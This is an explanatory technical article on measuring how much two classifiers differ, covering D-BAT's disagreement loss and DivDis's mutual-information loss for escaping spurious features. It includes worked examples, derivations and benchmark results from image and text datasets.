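# Measuring how much two classifiers differ: disagreement on unlabelled data and mutual information between predictions

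## Two classifiers that fit the same labels

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that learns from human-labelled examples to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Several classifiers can fit the same examples perfectly and still give different answers on other inputs. One way to find these alternatives is to train a second classifier that fits the labelled examples, called the source data, but differs from the first on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. There are two main ways to define this difference. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which rewards different answers on each input. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed DivDis, which pushes the two classifiers' answers towards statistical independence across the whole unlabelled set.

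*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network reduces its training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Lee and colleagues use a stricter version, in which every cow in the source data stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background then both fit the source labels perfectly. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right, but the source data contain none.

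A spurious feature predicts the label in the source data but not where the model will be used. Real data sets have them too. In one collection of chest X-rays that Lee and colleagues cite, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest as treatment. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then do badly on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

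D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data from the same distribution. A held-out test set is therefore no protection, because its cows also stand on grass. They distinguish this from another failure, in which the spurious feature improves accuracy on the source distribution. For example, doctors draw ink around skin lesions they believe to be cancerous. The ink may reflect information that the image lacks, so the most accurate classifier on such data has to use it. Under underspecification, the right classifier is as accurate as the others, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

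More data of the same kind may not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that if the spurious correlation is the same in every training environment, it can be impossible to identify the features that would generalise, even with unlimited data.

### Why ordinary training returns the simple answer

Training strongly favours some of the classifiers that fit the labels over others, so running it many times can't be relied on to collect the alternatives. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this bias on synthetic data whose features differ in complexity by design. They count one feature as simpler than another if it can separate the classes using a boundary with fewer straight pieces. Every coordinate of their data predicts the label perfectly on its own, but one needs only a single cut, while the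 others arrange the two classes in five alternating bands and need four cuts.

To find which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which removed its information about the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple coordinate, but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even with 249 complex coordinates and only one simple one. They also tested four standard image networks on images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. All four used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it could use only the vehicles. This preference for simple features can also lower accuracy. When Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple coordinate so that it could predict only 95% of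 labels, networks still relied on it alone and reached only about 95% accuracy, although other features in the same data predicted the labels perfectly.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this behaviour for a small case, a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, one batch of examples at a time. The true label is positive when two coordinates of the input have opposite signs. A third coordinate, the shortcut, matches the label on all but a small share of examples. The network's reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially fast at first. Once the shortcut classifies most examples with a wide margin, learning slows and the true feature stays suppressed. With high probability over the random starting weights and the data, the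 network ends up right on nearly every example where the shortcut works and wrong on nearly every example where it fails. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that if the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true feature as well.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains the preference for simple features as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the errors it leaves to be corrected. As data accumulate, a network moves to a more complex feature only if the reduction in errors outweighs the added length of the rule. It should therefore never abandon a shortcut that fits the source data perfectly, since there are no errors left to reduce.

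*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes simplicity bias as mostly good for generalisation, with the best amount depending on the task. The bias also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns features more evenly, on handwritten digits with a misleading pixel added. With a faint pixel, SGD did better because the digit was the dominant feature. With a bright pixel, SGD relied on the pixel and Muon did better.

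An obvious and easy remedy is to train several models from different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the examples. Shah and colleagues found that on their data the resulting ensembles still relied only on the simplest feature. Lee and colleagues tried it on photographs of birds in which every waterbird in the source data appears over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. An ensemble of two independently trained models reached 34.8%. Using some extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, because neither model had learned to recognize the birds well. Guessing would give about 50%.

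Seeds can still make a difference. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in the seed. The copies' accuracies on ordinary test images were almost identical, at 75.9% give or take 0.11 points. Across the applications they studied, however, performance on stress tests (evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour) varied with arbitrary choices such as the seed. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) also reports that independently trained digit classifiers disagree substantially on shifted inputs.

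Models vary less when they share a starting point. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), models fine-tuned from one pre-trained network tend to end up in the same region of weight space. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares 15 seeds of a fine-tuned model that predicts brain responses. The weight updates from different seeds were nearly at right angles to each other, yet the resulting changes in prediction had a correlation of 0.934. Very different weights can therefore compute nearly the same function, so a useful comparison has to look at the models' predictions. Changing the seed produces some variety, but nothing directs it towards the feature that matters, especially when a much easier feature already fits the labels.

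### What inputs without labels can show

If two classifiers each make errors on at most a fraction ε of the source distribution, they can disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of it. This is because each input has one true label, so at least one classifier is wrong wherever they disagree. If neither makes any errors (ε = 0), they agree on the whole source distribution and can differ only on inputs outside it.

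Two classifiers can be compared without knowing the correct labels. Given a photograph of a cow in the desert, the animal classifier returns "cow" and the background classifier returns "camel". The photograph is an ambiguous point, an input on which classifiers that fit the source data equally well give different labels. Lee and colleagues point out that using an unlabelled set also makes the search much smaller. One compares two finite lists of predictions instead of two functions over every possible input, and classifiers with the same list count as the same. The choice of inputs matters a good deal, because the two classifiers would produce matching lists on a thousand more photographs of cows on grass.

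Labels, or some other outside information, are needed only afterwards, to choose which classifier to keep. This can take very few labels, since one labelled image of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between these two. But it only works if training has produced the animal classifier, which is why the definition of "different" matters so much.

### The four-quadrant example

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-dimensional version of the problem, adapted from a task in Lee and colleagues. Each input is a point (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The source data fill two opposite quadrants, with label 0 in the upper left and label 1 in the lower right. A classifier with a vertical boundary, which predicts 1 wherever x₁ > 0, fits these labels perfectly, and so does one with a horizontal boundary,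 which predicts 1 wherever x₂ < 0.

| Quadrant | Source label | Vertical boundary (true) | Horizontal boundary (spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower-right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper-right | none | 1 | 0 |
| Lower-left | none | 0 | 1 |

The vertical boundary is the true one and corresponds to the animal in the photographs, while the horizontal boundary corresponds to the background. The upper-right and lower-left quadrants are ambiguous, and the two classifiers give different labels to every point in them.

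Benoit and colleagues assume that ordinary training has already found the horizontal boundary, so the task is to find a good second classifier. Ordinary training might not find that boundary, because the two boundaries are equally simple and every line through the origin that slopes up to the right also fits the source data. Lee and colleagues describe the diagonal as the simplest solution and the one that existing methods learn. In a three-dimensional version of the task, their independently trained models used a roughly equal mix of all the coordinates. The assumption represents cases where one feature is much easier to learn than the other, as with the digits and vehicles.

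### Measuring the difference

This example uses eight unlabelled points: three in the upper-left quadrant, three in the lower-right, and one in each ambiguous quadrant. The joint table records how often each pair of predictions occurs.

| | Vertical predicts 0 | Vertical predicts 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizontal predicts 0** | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Horizontal predicts 1** | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
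| **Total** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The totals, called marginals, are how often each classifier predicts each label, regardless of what the other predicts. Here both classifiers predict each label half the time.

The disagreement rate, d, is the share of points on which the predictions differ. It is the sum of the two off-diagonal cells, so d = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

Mutual information takes one more step. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is before anyone sees it. For a classifier that predicts label a with frequency p(a), the entropy is

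H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

in bits. A classifier that always gives the same label has entropy 0, and one that splits its predictions evenly between two labels has entropy 1. Mutual information (MI) is the amount by which one classifier's prediction reduces the entropy of the other's. To compute it, compare each cell of the joint table, p(a, b), with the product of its two marginals, which is what the cell would hold if the predictions were independent:

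MI = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

In the example every product is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The two cells of 3/8 are 1.5 times as large as independence would make them, and the two cells of 1/8 are half as large. Since log₂ 1.5 is about 0.585 and log₂ 0.5 is −1,

MI = 2 × (3/8 × 0.585) + 2 × (1/8 × (−1)) ≈ 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189 bits.

The vertical classifier's prediction has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the horizontal classifier's prediction for the same point reduces this to about 0.811 bits. MI is zero exactly when the predictions are independent. With two points in each quadrant, all four cells would hold 1/4, so MI would be zero and d would be 1/2.

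Disagreement is also meaningful for a single input, because two labels either match or they don't, but mutual information describes a pattern across a set of inputs. A table built from one input has only one nonzero cell, so MI = 0 whatever the labels are.

Benoit and colleagues define the spurious ratio, r, of a data set as the share of points on which the spurious classifier and the true labelling agree. In the source data r is 1. A value of 0.5 means that the spurious classifier is no guide to the true label, and a value of 0 means that it is always wrong. The eight points have r = 6/8 = 0.75, which equals 1 − d because the table compares the spurious classifier with the true one. This equality need not hold during training, because r is fixed once the unlabelled data is collected, while d changes as the second model learns.

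Suppose two classifiers give opposite labels on every unlabelled point, and each predicts both labels equally often. Their disagreement rate is 1, the maximum possible difference. The mutual information between their predictions is also at its maximum, 1 bit, so by that measure they don't differ at all.

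## Rewarding disagreement point by point

D-BAT uses the disagreement rate. Pagliardini and colleagues derive it from a bound on how badly a first model could perform on new data.

### From an error bound to a second model

Suppose ordinary training has produced a model, h₁, that fits the source data, and we want to use it on new, unlabelled inputs. Its error there is the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with the true labelling. We can't compute this error without labels, but we can work out how large it could be.

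The derivation assumes that some classifier, h*, fits the source data and also classifies the new inputs correctly. In the cow and camel example, h* is the classifier that recognises the animal.

1. Since h* gives the true label on every new input, the error of h₁ there equals the disagreement rate between h₁ and h*.
2. h* is one of the classifiers that fit the source data, although nobody knows which one.
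3. The disagreement between h₁ and h* therefore can't exceed the largest disagreement between h₁ and any classifier that fits the source data.

In symbols,

error of h₁ on new inputs = d(h₁, h*) ≤ max d(h₁, h₂),

where the maximum is over every h₂ that fits the source data.

In the four-quadrant example, let h₁ be the horizontal boundary and take the same eight unlabelled points. A classifier that fits the source data can differ from h₁ only on the two ambiguous points, so the largest possible disagreement is 1/4. The vertical boundary reaches this maximum, and because it is the true boundary, the bound equals h₁'s actual error. If the true labels had matched h₁ on one of the ambiguous points, h₁'s error would have been 1/8 and the bound would still have been 1/4.

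The h₂ that gives the maximum fits the source labels and otherwise disagrees with h₁ as much as possible. D-BAT trains this h₂.

The bound limits the error of h₁ but does not show that h₂ is accurate. Pagliardini and colleagues keep h₂ because h* could be anywhere among the classifiers that fit the source data, so a set of models that are far apart is more likely to include one close to h*. With two labels, if h₁ and h₂ disagree on every ambiguous point, exactly one of them is right on each. If h₁ is wrong on all of these points, h₂ is right on all of them. But if h₁ is right on half, h₂ is right only on the other half, and neither model is h*.

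Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar worst-case model only for measurement. They train a "critic" to agree with a given classifier on source data and disagree with it on new data. They estimate an upper limit on the classifier's error from its source error, the critic's extra disagreement on the new data and an allowance for sampling. Across 11 image benchmarks, the main version of this limit held in about 99% of cases, but in only 75% when the classifier was trained with a method that makes source and new data hard to tell apart. Rosenfeld and Garg also remark that the true labelling is never the worst case, because the classifier would then get every new input wrong. This is a good reason to trust the limit, though it also casts doubt on whether a maximally disagreeing model is itself correct.

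### Discrepancy in domain adaptation

The bound comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to use labelled data from one distribution to make predictions on another. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the discrepancy distance between two distributions P and Q. For classification it is

disc(P, Q) = max | d_P(h, h′) − d_Q(h, h′) |,

where d_P is the disagreement rate on P, d_Q is the disagreement rate on Q, and the maximum is over all pairs of classifiers that the learner could consider. No labels are necessary, and a finite sample from each distribution is enough for an estimate. Mansour and colleagues proved that this distance helps to bound the error on new data. In the simplest case, where one available classifier is right on both distributions, a model's error on the new data is at most its source error plus the discrepancy.

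However, the maximum is taken over all pairs, including classifiers that fit the source labels very badly. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, point out that the pair with the largest difference may not be among the candidates a learning algorithm would consider, which makes methods based on this maximum too conservative. They replaced one of the two sets of classifiers with a smaller set that could contain a good approximation of the true labelling.

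Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, instead allow only classifiers whose source error is at most some value r (unrelated to the spurious ratio). In their example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the true label changes at 1/2. The source data lie in a narrow band around 1/2, while the new data spread over the whole interval. Any threshold that does well on the source data has to lie inside the band, so it also does well on the new data, and the restricted discrepancy is 0. The original discrepancy is close to its maximum of 1, which wrongly suggests that the source data are of little use.

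D-BAT applies a restriction of this kind by fixing one member of the pair as h₁ and requiring the other to fit the source data as well as possible. Pagliardini and colleagues say that this makes their bound tighter than the standard one when the source task and the new task are closely related. Zhang and colleagues note that if r is too small, the restriction can exclude the classifier that does best on the two distributions together, and the bound may then fail. D-BAT avoids this problem by assuming that h* fits the source data.

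### The loss

A count of disagreements is no use to gradient descent, because a small change in a network's weights usually leaves every predicted label as it was. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore use soft predictions, meaning each model's probabilities over the labels. They also replace the strict requirement that h₂ fit the source data with a weighted sum of two goals. For two labels, the penalty for agreeing on an unlabelled point is

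A = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the labels would differ if one drew a label at random from each model's prediction, independently. The second model minimises

(average loss on the source labels) + α × (average of A over the unlabelled points),

where the penalty weight, α, sets how much disagreement counts.

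If h₁ is certain that the photograph of a cow in the desert shows a camel, the expression in brackets is the probability that h₂ gives to "cow". The penalty is 2.30 when this probability is 0.1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0.11 when it is 0.9 (using natural logarithms). Ordinary training would give the same penalties if someone had labelled the photograph "cow". So when h₁ is certain, D-BAT amounts to training h₂ on the unlabelled data with h₁'s answers reversed.

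In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee for the smooth penalty −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the second model gives to the first model's label. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimising this penalty together with the usual source loss also achieves the best possible trade-off between actual disagreements and actual source errors. D-BAT's binary loss takes this form when h₁ is certain, but Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's loss in general has no such guarantee.

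### Training one model after the other

D-BAT first trains h₁ in the ordinary way, then freezes it. It starts h₂ from random weights. At each step it draws labelled source examples and unlabelled inputs, computes the combined loss and updates h₂. Small batches are enough because the penalty is a sum over separate points.

The derivation applies equally to both models, so the more natural procedure might seem to be training them together on

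½ (source loss of h₁ + source loss of h₂) + α × (average of A).

Pagliardini and colleagues had some success training both models simultaneously, but they found the training unstable and advise against it. In their two-dimensional example, sequential training gave two simple models that differed from each other. Simultaneous training also gave two different models, but both had more complicated boundaries, and neither was the model that ordinary training finds. They consider this a loss because nobody knows in advance which features are spurious, so the simplest model may be the right one.

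For the same two-dimensional example, they created the unlabelled points by searching near each training point for a small change that would make the two models disagree. This doesn't work for deep networks on images, because a change too small to notice is usually enough to make them disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses a cruder change. It blurs about 30% of its training images, then trains several output layers to give the correct labels on the clean images and to differ on the blurred ones.

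### A case where the second feature is guaranteed

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a very simple setting (Theorem 3.1). Each input has two binary features, C and S, which could stand for colour and shape. In the source data both always equal the label Y, so the only examples are C = S = Y = 0 and C = S = Y = 1, each half the time. If the first model predicts C and ignores S, the second model will predict S and ignore C.

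There are only four possible inputs, so the proof can take them one by one.

| C | S | First model | Second model | Reason for the second model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | it has to fit the source data |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | it has to fit the source data |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | it has to disagree with the first model |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | it has to disagree with the first model |

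On the last two inputs the average penalty is

½ [ −log p₂(0 | C=1, S=0) − log p₂(1 | C=0, S=1) ],

which falls to zero only when both probabilities are 1. The second model's column is then identical to the column for S.

This proof works because the unlabelled data consist only of the two ambiguous points. The theorem instead describes the unlabelled data as uniform over every combination of C, S and Y that is absent from the source data. Taken literally, this would include C = S = 0 with the label 1, which is identical to a source example once the label is removed. The second model would have to predict 0 there to fit the source data and 1 to disagree with the first model, which would make the penalty infinite. The average in the proof leaves such inputs out.

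The setting is also small enough that only one function fits the source data and disagrees on both ambiguous inputs. With photographs, a great many functions do, and most don't correspond to any feature a person would recognise. Pagliardini and colleagues expect the result to carry over as long as the unlabelled data contain the features in varied combinations.

### Accuracy on six data sets

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with pairs of models on six image data sets. For three of the sets, they made the spurious feature match the label perfectly in the source data.

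- In Colored-MNIST, each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour. In the test images the colours are random, so only the shape shows the label. (D-BAT handles more than two labels by treating one label as a class and all the rest as another.)
- In MNIST/Fashion-MNIST, each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a coat or a dress. The digit and the garment always match in the source data. In the test data the digit is random and the garment shows the label.
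- MNIST/CIFAR works in the same way, with cars and trucks in place of the clothes.

The other three are standard benchmarks. In Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether a tissue image shows cancer, and the test images come from a hospital that is not in the source data. Waterbirds has the same two kinds of bird as the photographs in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but here the background matches the bird in 95% of source images and half of test images. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object. The models learned from product pictures and clip art and were tested on real-world photographs.

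The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first for ordinary training and then for D-BAT. Each figure is for the model in the pair that did better on labelled validation data.

| Data set | Unlabelled data like the test data | Unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3 → 90.2 | 27.1 → 90.1 |
| MNIST/Fashion-MNIST | 52.9 → 94.8 | 52.9 → 89.0 |
| MNIST/CIFAR | 50.0 → 73.3 | 50.0 → 58.0 |
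| Camelyon17 | 80.3 → 93.1 | 80.3 → 88.8 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 → 88.7 | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4 → 51.1 | 51.7 → 51.7 |

On the first three data sets, ordinary training did little better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten digits and 50% with two classes. D-BAT's second model clearly learned something about the feature the first had ignored. Methods that look for exceptions in the source data can't do this. Some, for example, train a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, but here the first model gets none wrong.

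The last column shows how much D-BAT depends on its unlabelled data. For Colored-MNIST, Pagliardini and colleagues trained and tested on digits 0 to 4 and used randomly coloured digits 5 to 9 as the unlabelled data, which worked just as well. For MNIST/CIFAR, they replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled images with other subjects, such as frogs and cats, and most of the improvement disappeared.

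The results on the standard benchmarks are mixed. The gain on Camelyon17 is large, even when the unlabelled images come from a different hospital. The gain on Waterbirds is 2.7 points, averaged over all test images, so it can't be compared with Lee and colleagues' worst-case figures, which also come from a harder version of the data. The change on Office-Home is smaller than the variation between random seeds. Office-Home has no deliberately built-in spurious feature, and there may be no single alternative feature for a second model to find.

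Part of the improvement could come from using labels to choose the better model of each pair. Pagliardini and colleagues also report the accuracy of the two models' combined predictions, which avoids that choice. On Camelyon17, the combined accuracy was 91.9% for D-BAT and 80.9% for two ordinary models. On Waterbirds, the figures were 87.5% and 85.8%. Most of the gain on Camelyon17 therefore doesn't depend on choosing between the models, although setting the penalty weight still involved labelled data.

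### Why the penalty weight varies a millionfold

The best value of α ranged from 1 to 10⁻⁶, depending on the experiment. It was 10⁻⁴ for Waterbirds, 10⁻⁵ for Office-Home and 10⁻⁶ for Camelyon17. One of the two explanations Pagliardini and colleagues give is network size. A large network can more easily disagree on the unlabelled data without using a different feature to classify the source data, so it needs a smaller α than a small network.

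Their other explanation is that when the unlabelled data resemble the source data and the first model already does well on both, strong disagreement can force the second model to give wrong answers. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, describe the same conflict in Rosenfeld and Garg's method. Where source and new data overlap, one part of the loss pushes the critic to agree with the classifier and the other to disagree. This makes training unstable and produces critics that disagree more than they should.

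A short calculation shows what α does here. Suppose h₁ is certain and correct about an input that is w times as common in the unlabelled data as in the source data. If h₂ is flexible enough to give any prediction at any input, the combined loss is lowest when the probability it gives to the correct label is

q = 1 / (1 + αw).

For an input that is equally common in both sets (w = 1), α = 1 gives q = 0.5, so the second model guesses on an input whose label it could have learned. With α = 0.01, q rises to 0.99. An ambiguous input that never occurs in the source data has no source loss to oppose the penalty, so complete disagreement is optimal however small α is. A small α can therefore preserve the correct answers on familiar inputs and still produce disagreement on unfamiliar ones. Real networks are less flexible, because changing the prediction on one input also changes it on similar inputs.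 A very small α may also have little effect if training is limited.

Camelyon17 shows why the weight had to be small. The ordinary model is right on 80.3% of the test images and there are only two labels, so a second model that disagreed with it everywhere would be right on 19.7%. To reach 93.1%, a second model must disagree with a first model that is 80.3% accurate on between 13% and 27% of the images. The derivation maximises disagreement, but the best result came from a model that disagreed on a minority of points.

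Some methods reduce the conflict without searching for the right α. Mishra and Liu train a separate classifier to tell source inputs from new ones, and give less weight to disagreement on new inputs that look like source inputs. Marchant and colleagues describe a related method that sets α to about 1/N, where N is the number of source examples. At that weight, disagreeing on every unlabelled point counts for no more than classifying one source example correctly.

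Pagliardini and colleagues instead tried a range of values on each of the three benchmarks and kept the one that gave the highest average accuracy on labelled validation data. For Camelyon17 the best value was the smallest they tried, so an even smaller one might have done better.

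## Rewarding statistical independence

DivDis trains two classifiers to minimise the mutual information between their predictions across the unlabelled data, so that one classifier's prediction gives no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues considered rewarding disagreement directly, as D-BAT does, but rejected the idea because a model and its exact opposite disagree on every input while using the same features.

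### One network with several heads

DivDis trains a single network with several output layers, or heads, whereas D-BAT trains separate networks one after the other. The shared body of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, and each head turns that list into probabilities over the labels. A network with two heads makes two predictions for every image, so it counts as two classifiers. These classifiers share nearly all their weights, because each head is only linear, as Benoit and colleagues note. Adding a head takes little extra computation, but the head can use a feature only if the shared body extracts it.

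Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs.
2. Compute each head's cross-entropy on the source batch. This is the usual classification loss, the average of −log of the probability that the head gives to the correct label.
3. Compute the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled batch.
4. Compute a penalty, M, for any head whose marginal on the unlabelled batch is far from an expected one.
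5. Add these up and update the body and all the heads together.

The quantity to minimise is

Σ (cross-entropy of each head) + λ₁ × Σ (MI of each pair) + λ₂ × Σ (M of each head),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the user sets. A step takes about twice as long as a step of ordinary training because the network has to process two batches.

Lee and colleagues tracked the losses and the two heads' boundaries during training on the four-quadrant task. For roughly the first 100 steps, the cross-entropy fell while the mutual information rose, and the two heads had similar boundaries. After that, both losses fell and the boundaries moved apart, until one head was much more accurate on the unlabelled data than an ordinary model. One head still learned the true boundary in a harder version of the task, where noise added to the source data meant that this boundary no longer separated the classes perfectly.

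### From probabilities to mutual information

Lee and colleagues write mutual information as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability table P is from another table Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q).

The KL divergence between two tables P and Q is zero only when they are identical. If P is the joint table of the two heads' predictions and Q is the product of their marginals, the KL divergence is the mutual information defined earlier. The published code uses natural logarithms, so its result is in nats instead of bits (1 bit is about 0.693 nats).

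The code uses soft predictions instead of counting labels. For each unlabelled input, it multiplies the probability that the first head gives to label a by the probability that the second head gives to label b, for every pair of labels. It averages these products over the batch to get the joint table. It also averages each head's probabilities over the batch to get the marginals, and multiplies the two marginals to get Q. The two tables differ only in whether the code multiplies before or after averaging. For a batch of one input, the order makes no difference, so the mutual information is zero.

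The table covers a batch of four points, one from each quadrant of the earlier example. Early in training, both heads might be close to the horizontal boundary and give a probability of 0.9 to the label they favour. The last four columns give the products for each pair of labels, with the first head's label first.

| Point | Head 1, probability of label 1 | Head 2, probability of label 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
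|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Lower-right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Upper-right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Lower-left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Both marginals are even, so independent heads would have 0.25 in every cell. The mutual information is

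2 × 0.41 × ln(0.41/0.25) + 2 × 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.25) ≈ 0.406 − 0.184 = 0.222 nats.

If the second head switches to the vertical boundary, its predictions on the upper-left and lower-right points stay the same, as the source labels require, but it now gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 in the upper-right and 0.1 in the lower-left. The products become 0.09, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.09 for the upper-right point, and 0.09, 0.01, 0.81 and 0.09 for the lower-left point. All four averages are then 0.25, and the mutual information is zero. If the second head had changed its answer only on the upper-right point, the mutual information would have been 0.063 nats, so the loss also rewards changing just one of the two answers.

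The printed code and the printed formula scale the mutual information differently, which matters to anyone reproducing the method. The code puts the mutual information of each pair of heads in a square grid, sets the duplicate entries and the diagonal to zero, and averages over the whole grid. With two heads, only one of the four cells keeps its value, so the code returns a quarter of the mutual information, or 0.055 in the example. The formula sums over ordered pairs, which counts the mutual information twice. The same λ₁ therefore has eight times as much effect in the formula as in the code. Most of the experiments use λ₁ = 10. Lee, Yao and Finn say in *DivDis*, the paper's code repository, that all the experiments share one implementation of this loss. If that implementation matches the printed code, setting λ₁ to 10 adds 2.5 times the mutual information to the loss when there are two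 heads.

### Why the marginals need a penalty

A head that always predicts the same label has zero mutual information with every other head, because its prediction has no uncertainty for another head's prediction to reduce.

This can happen even when the head fits the source data perfectly. Suppose the unlabelled points in the four-quadrant task all come from the two ambiguous quadrants. A head that predicts 0 in the upper-left quadrant and 1 everywhere else gets every source label right and gives every unlabelled point the label 1. This requires a network that can learn a curved boundary. The cross-entropy and the mutual information are both as low as they can be, but the head has not learned the vertical boundary. D-BAT doesn't have this problem in the same form, because a second model that always predicted 1 would still incur a penalty wherever the first model predicted 1.

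DivDis deals with this through the extra penalty, which is also a KL divergence:

M = Σ p(a) ln[ p(a) / π(a) ].

Here p(a) is the head's marginal for label a on the unlabelled data, and π(a) is the prior, which is how often the user expects that label to occur. With two labels and an even prior, M is 0 for a head that predicts each label half the time, 0.368 for one that splits its predictions 90 to 10, and 0.693 for one that always predicts the same label.

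Nobody knows the true label frequencies in the unlabelled data, so the prior is a guess. Lee and colleagues suggest using the frequencies in the source data if the two sets are likely to be similar. They tried a range of priors on Waterbirds and found that the choice made little difference. Even with a prior of 0.1, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was close to 80%.

The penalty is weaker when one label is rare. If the prior is 90% "healthy" and 10% "ill", a head that always predicts "healthy" has an M of only ln(1/0.9), about 0.105.

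Uneven labels also affect how often independent heads agree. Suppose two heads independently predict "healthy" for 90% of a set of scans each. Both predict "healthy" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the scans and both predict "ill" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Their mutual information is zero, and M is also zero if the prior matches.

How often independent heads disagree depends on their marginals, though Lee and colleagues write that independence directly implies disagreement. If either head's marginal is even, independent heads disagree on half of the points, whatever the other head's marginal. If both heads always predict "healthy", they are independent but never disagree. In the scan example, where each head predicts "ill" for 10% of scans, independent heads disagree on 18%. This is close to the maximum of 20%, which occurs when the heads never predict "ill" for the same scan.

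### Accuracy when the shortcut always works

Most of the experiments use source data in which a spurious feature predicts every label. For Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues started with 4,795 training photographs and removed the 240 in which the background didn't match the bird. As unlabelled data, they used the original validation photographs, which include all four combinations of bird and background. After training, they chose the better of two heads using 16 labelled images.

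The chosen head reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary two-model ensemble. Using extra labels to choose a model barely helped the ensemble, so the labels can't explain most of this difference. But only DivDis used the unlabelled photographs, so the comparison shows the value of the whole method, including this extra data, and not of mutual information in particular.

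Lee and colleagues ran similar tests on two other datasets. CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for attributes such as hair and expression. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are the shortcut in MultiNLI because they often appear in contradictions.

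The table compares DivDis with ordinary training and two methods for dealing with spurious features, Group DRO and JTT (Just Train Twice). Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group of examples has the highest loss. JTT gives extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. The figures are accuracy on the worst group in per cent, and the fourth column gives the better of Group DRO and JTT. Guessing would give 33% on MultiNLI and 50% on every other task.

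| Label | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO or JTT | DivDis without M | DivDis with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
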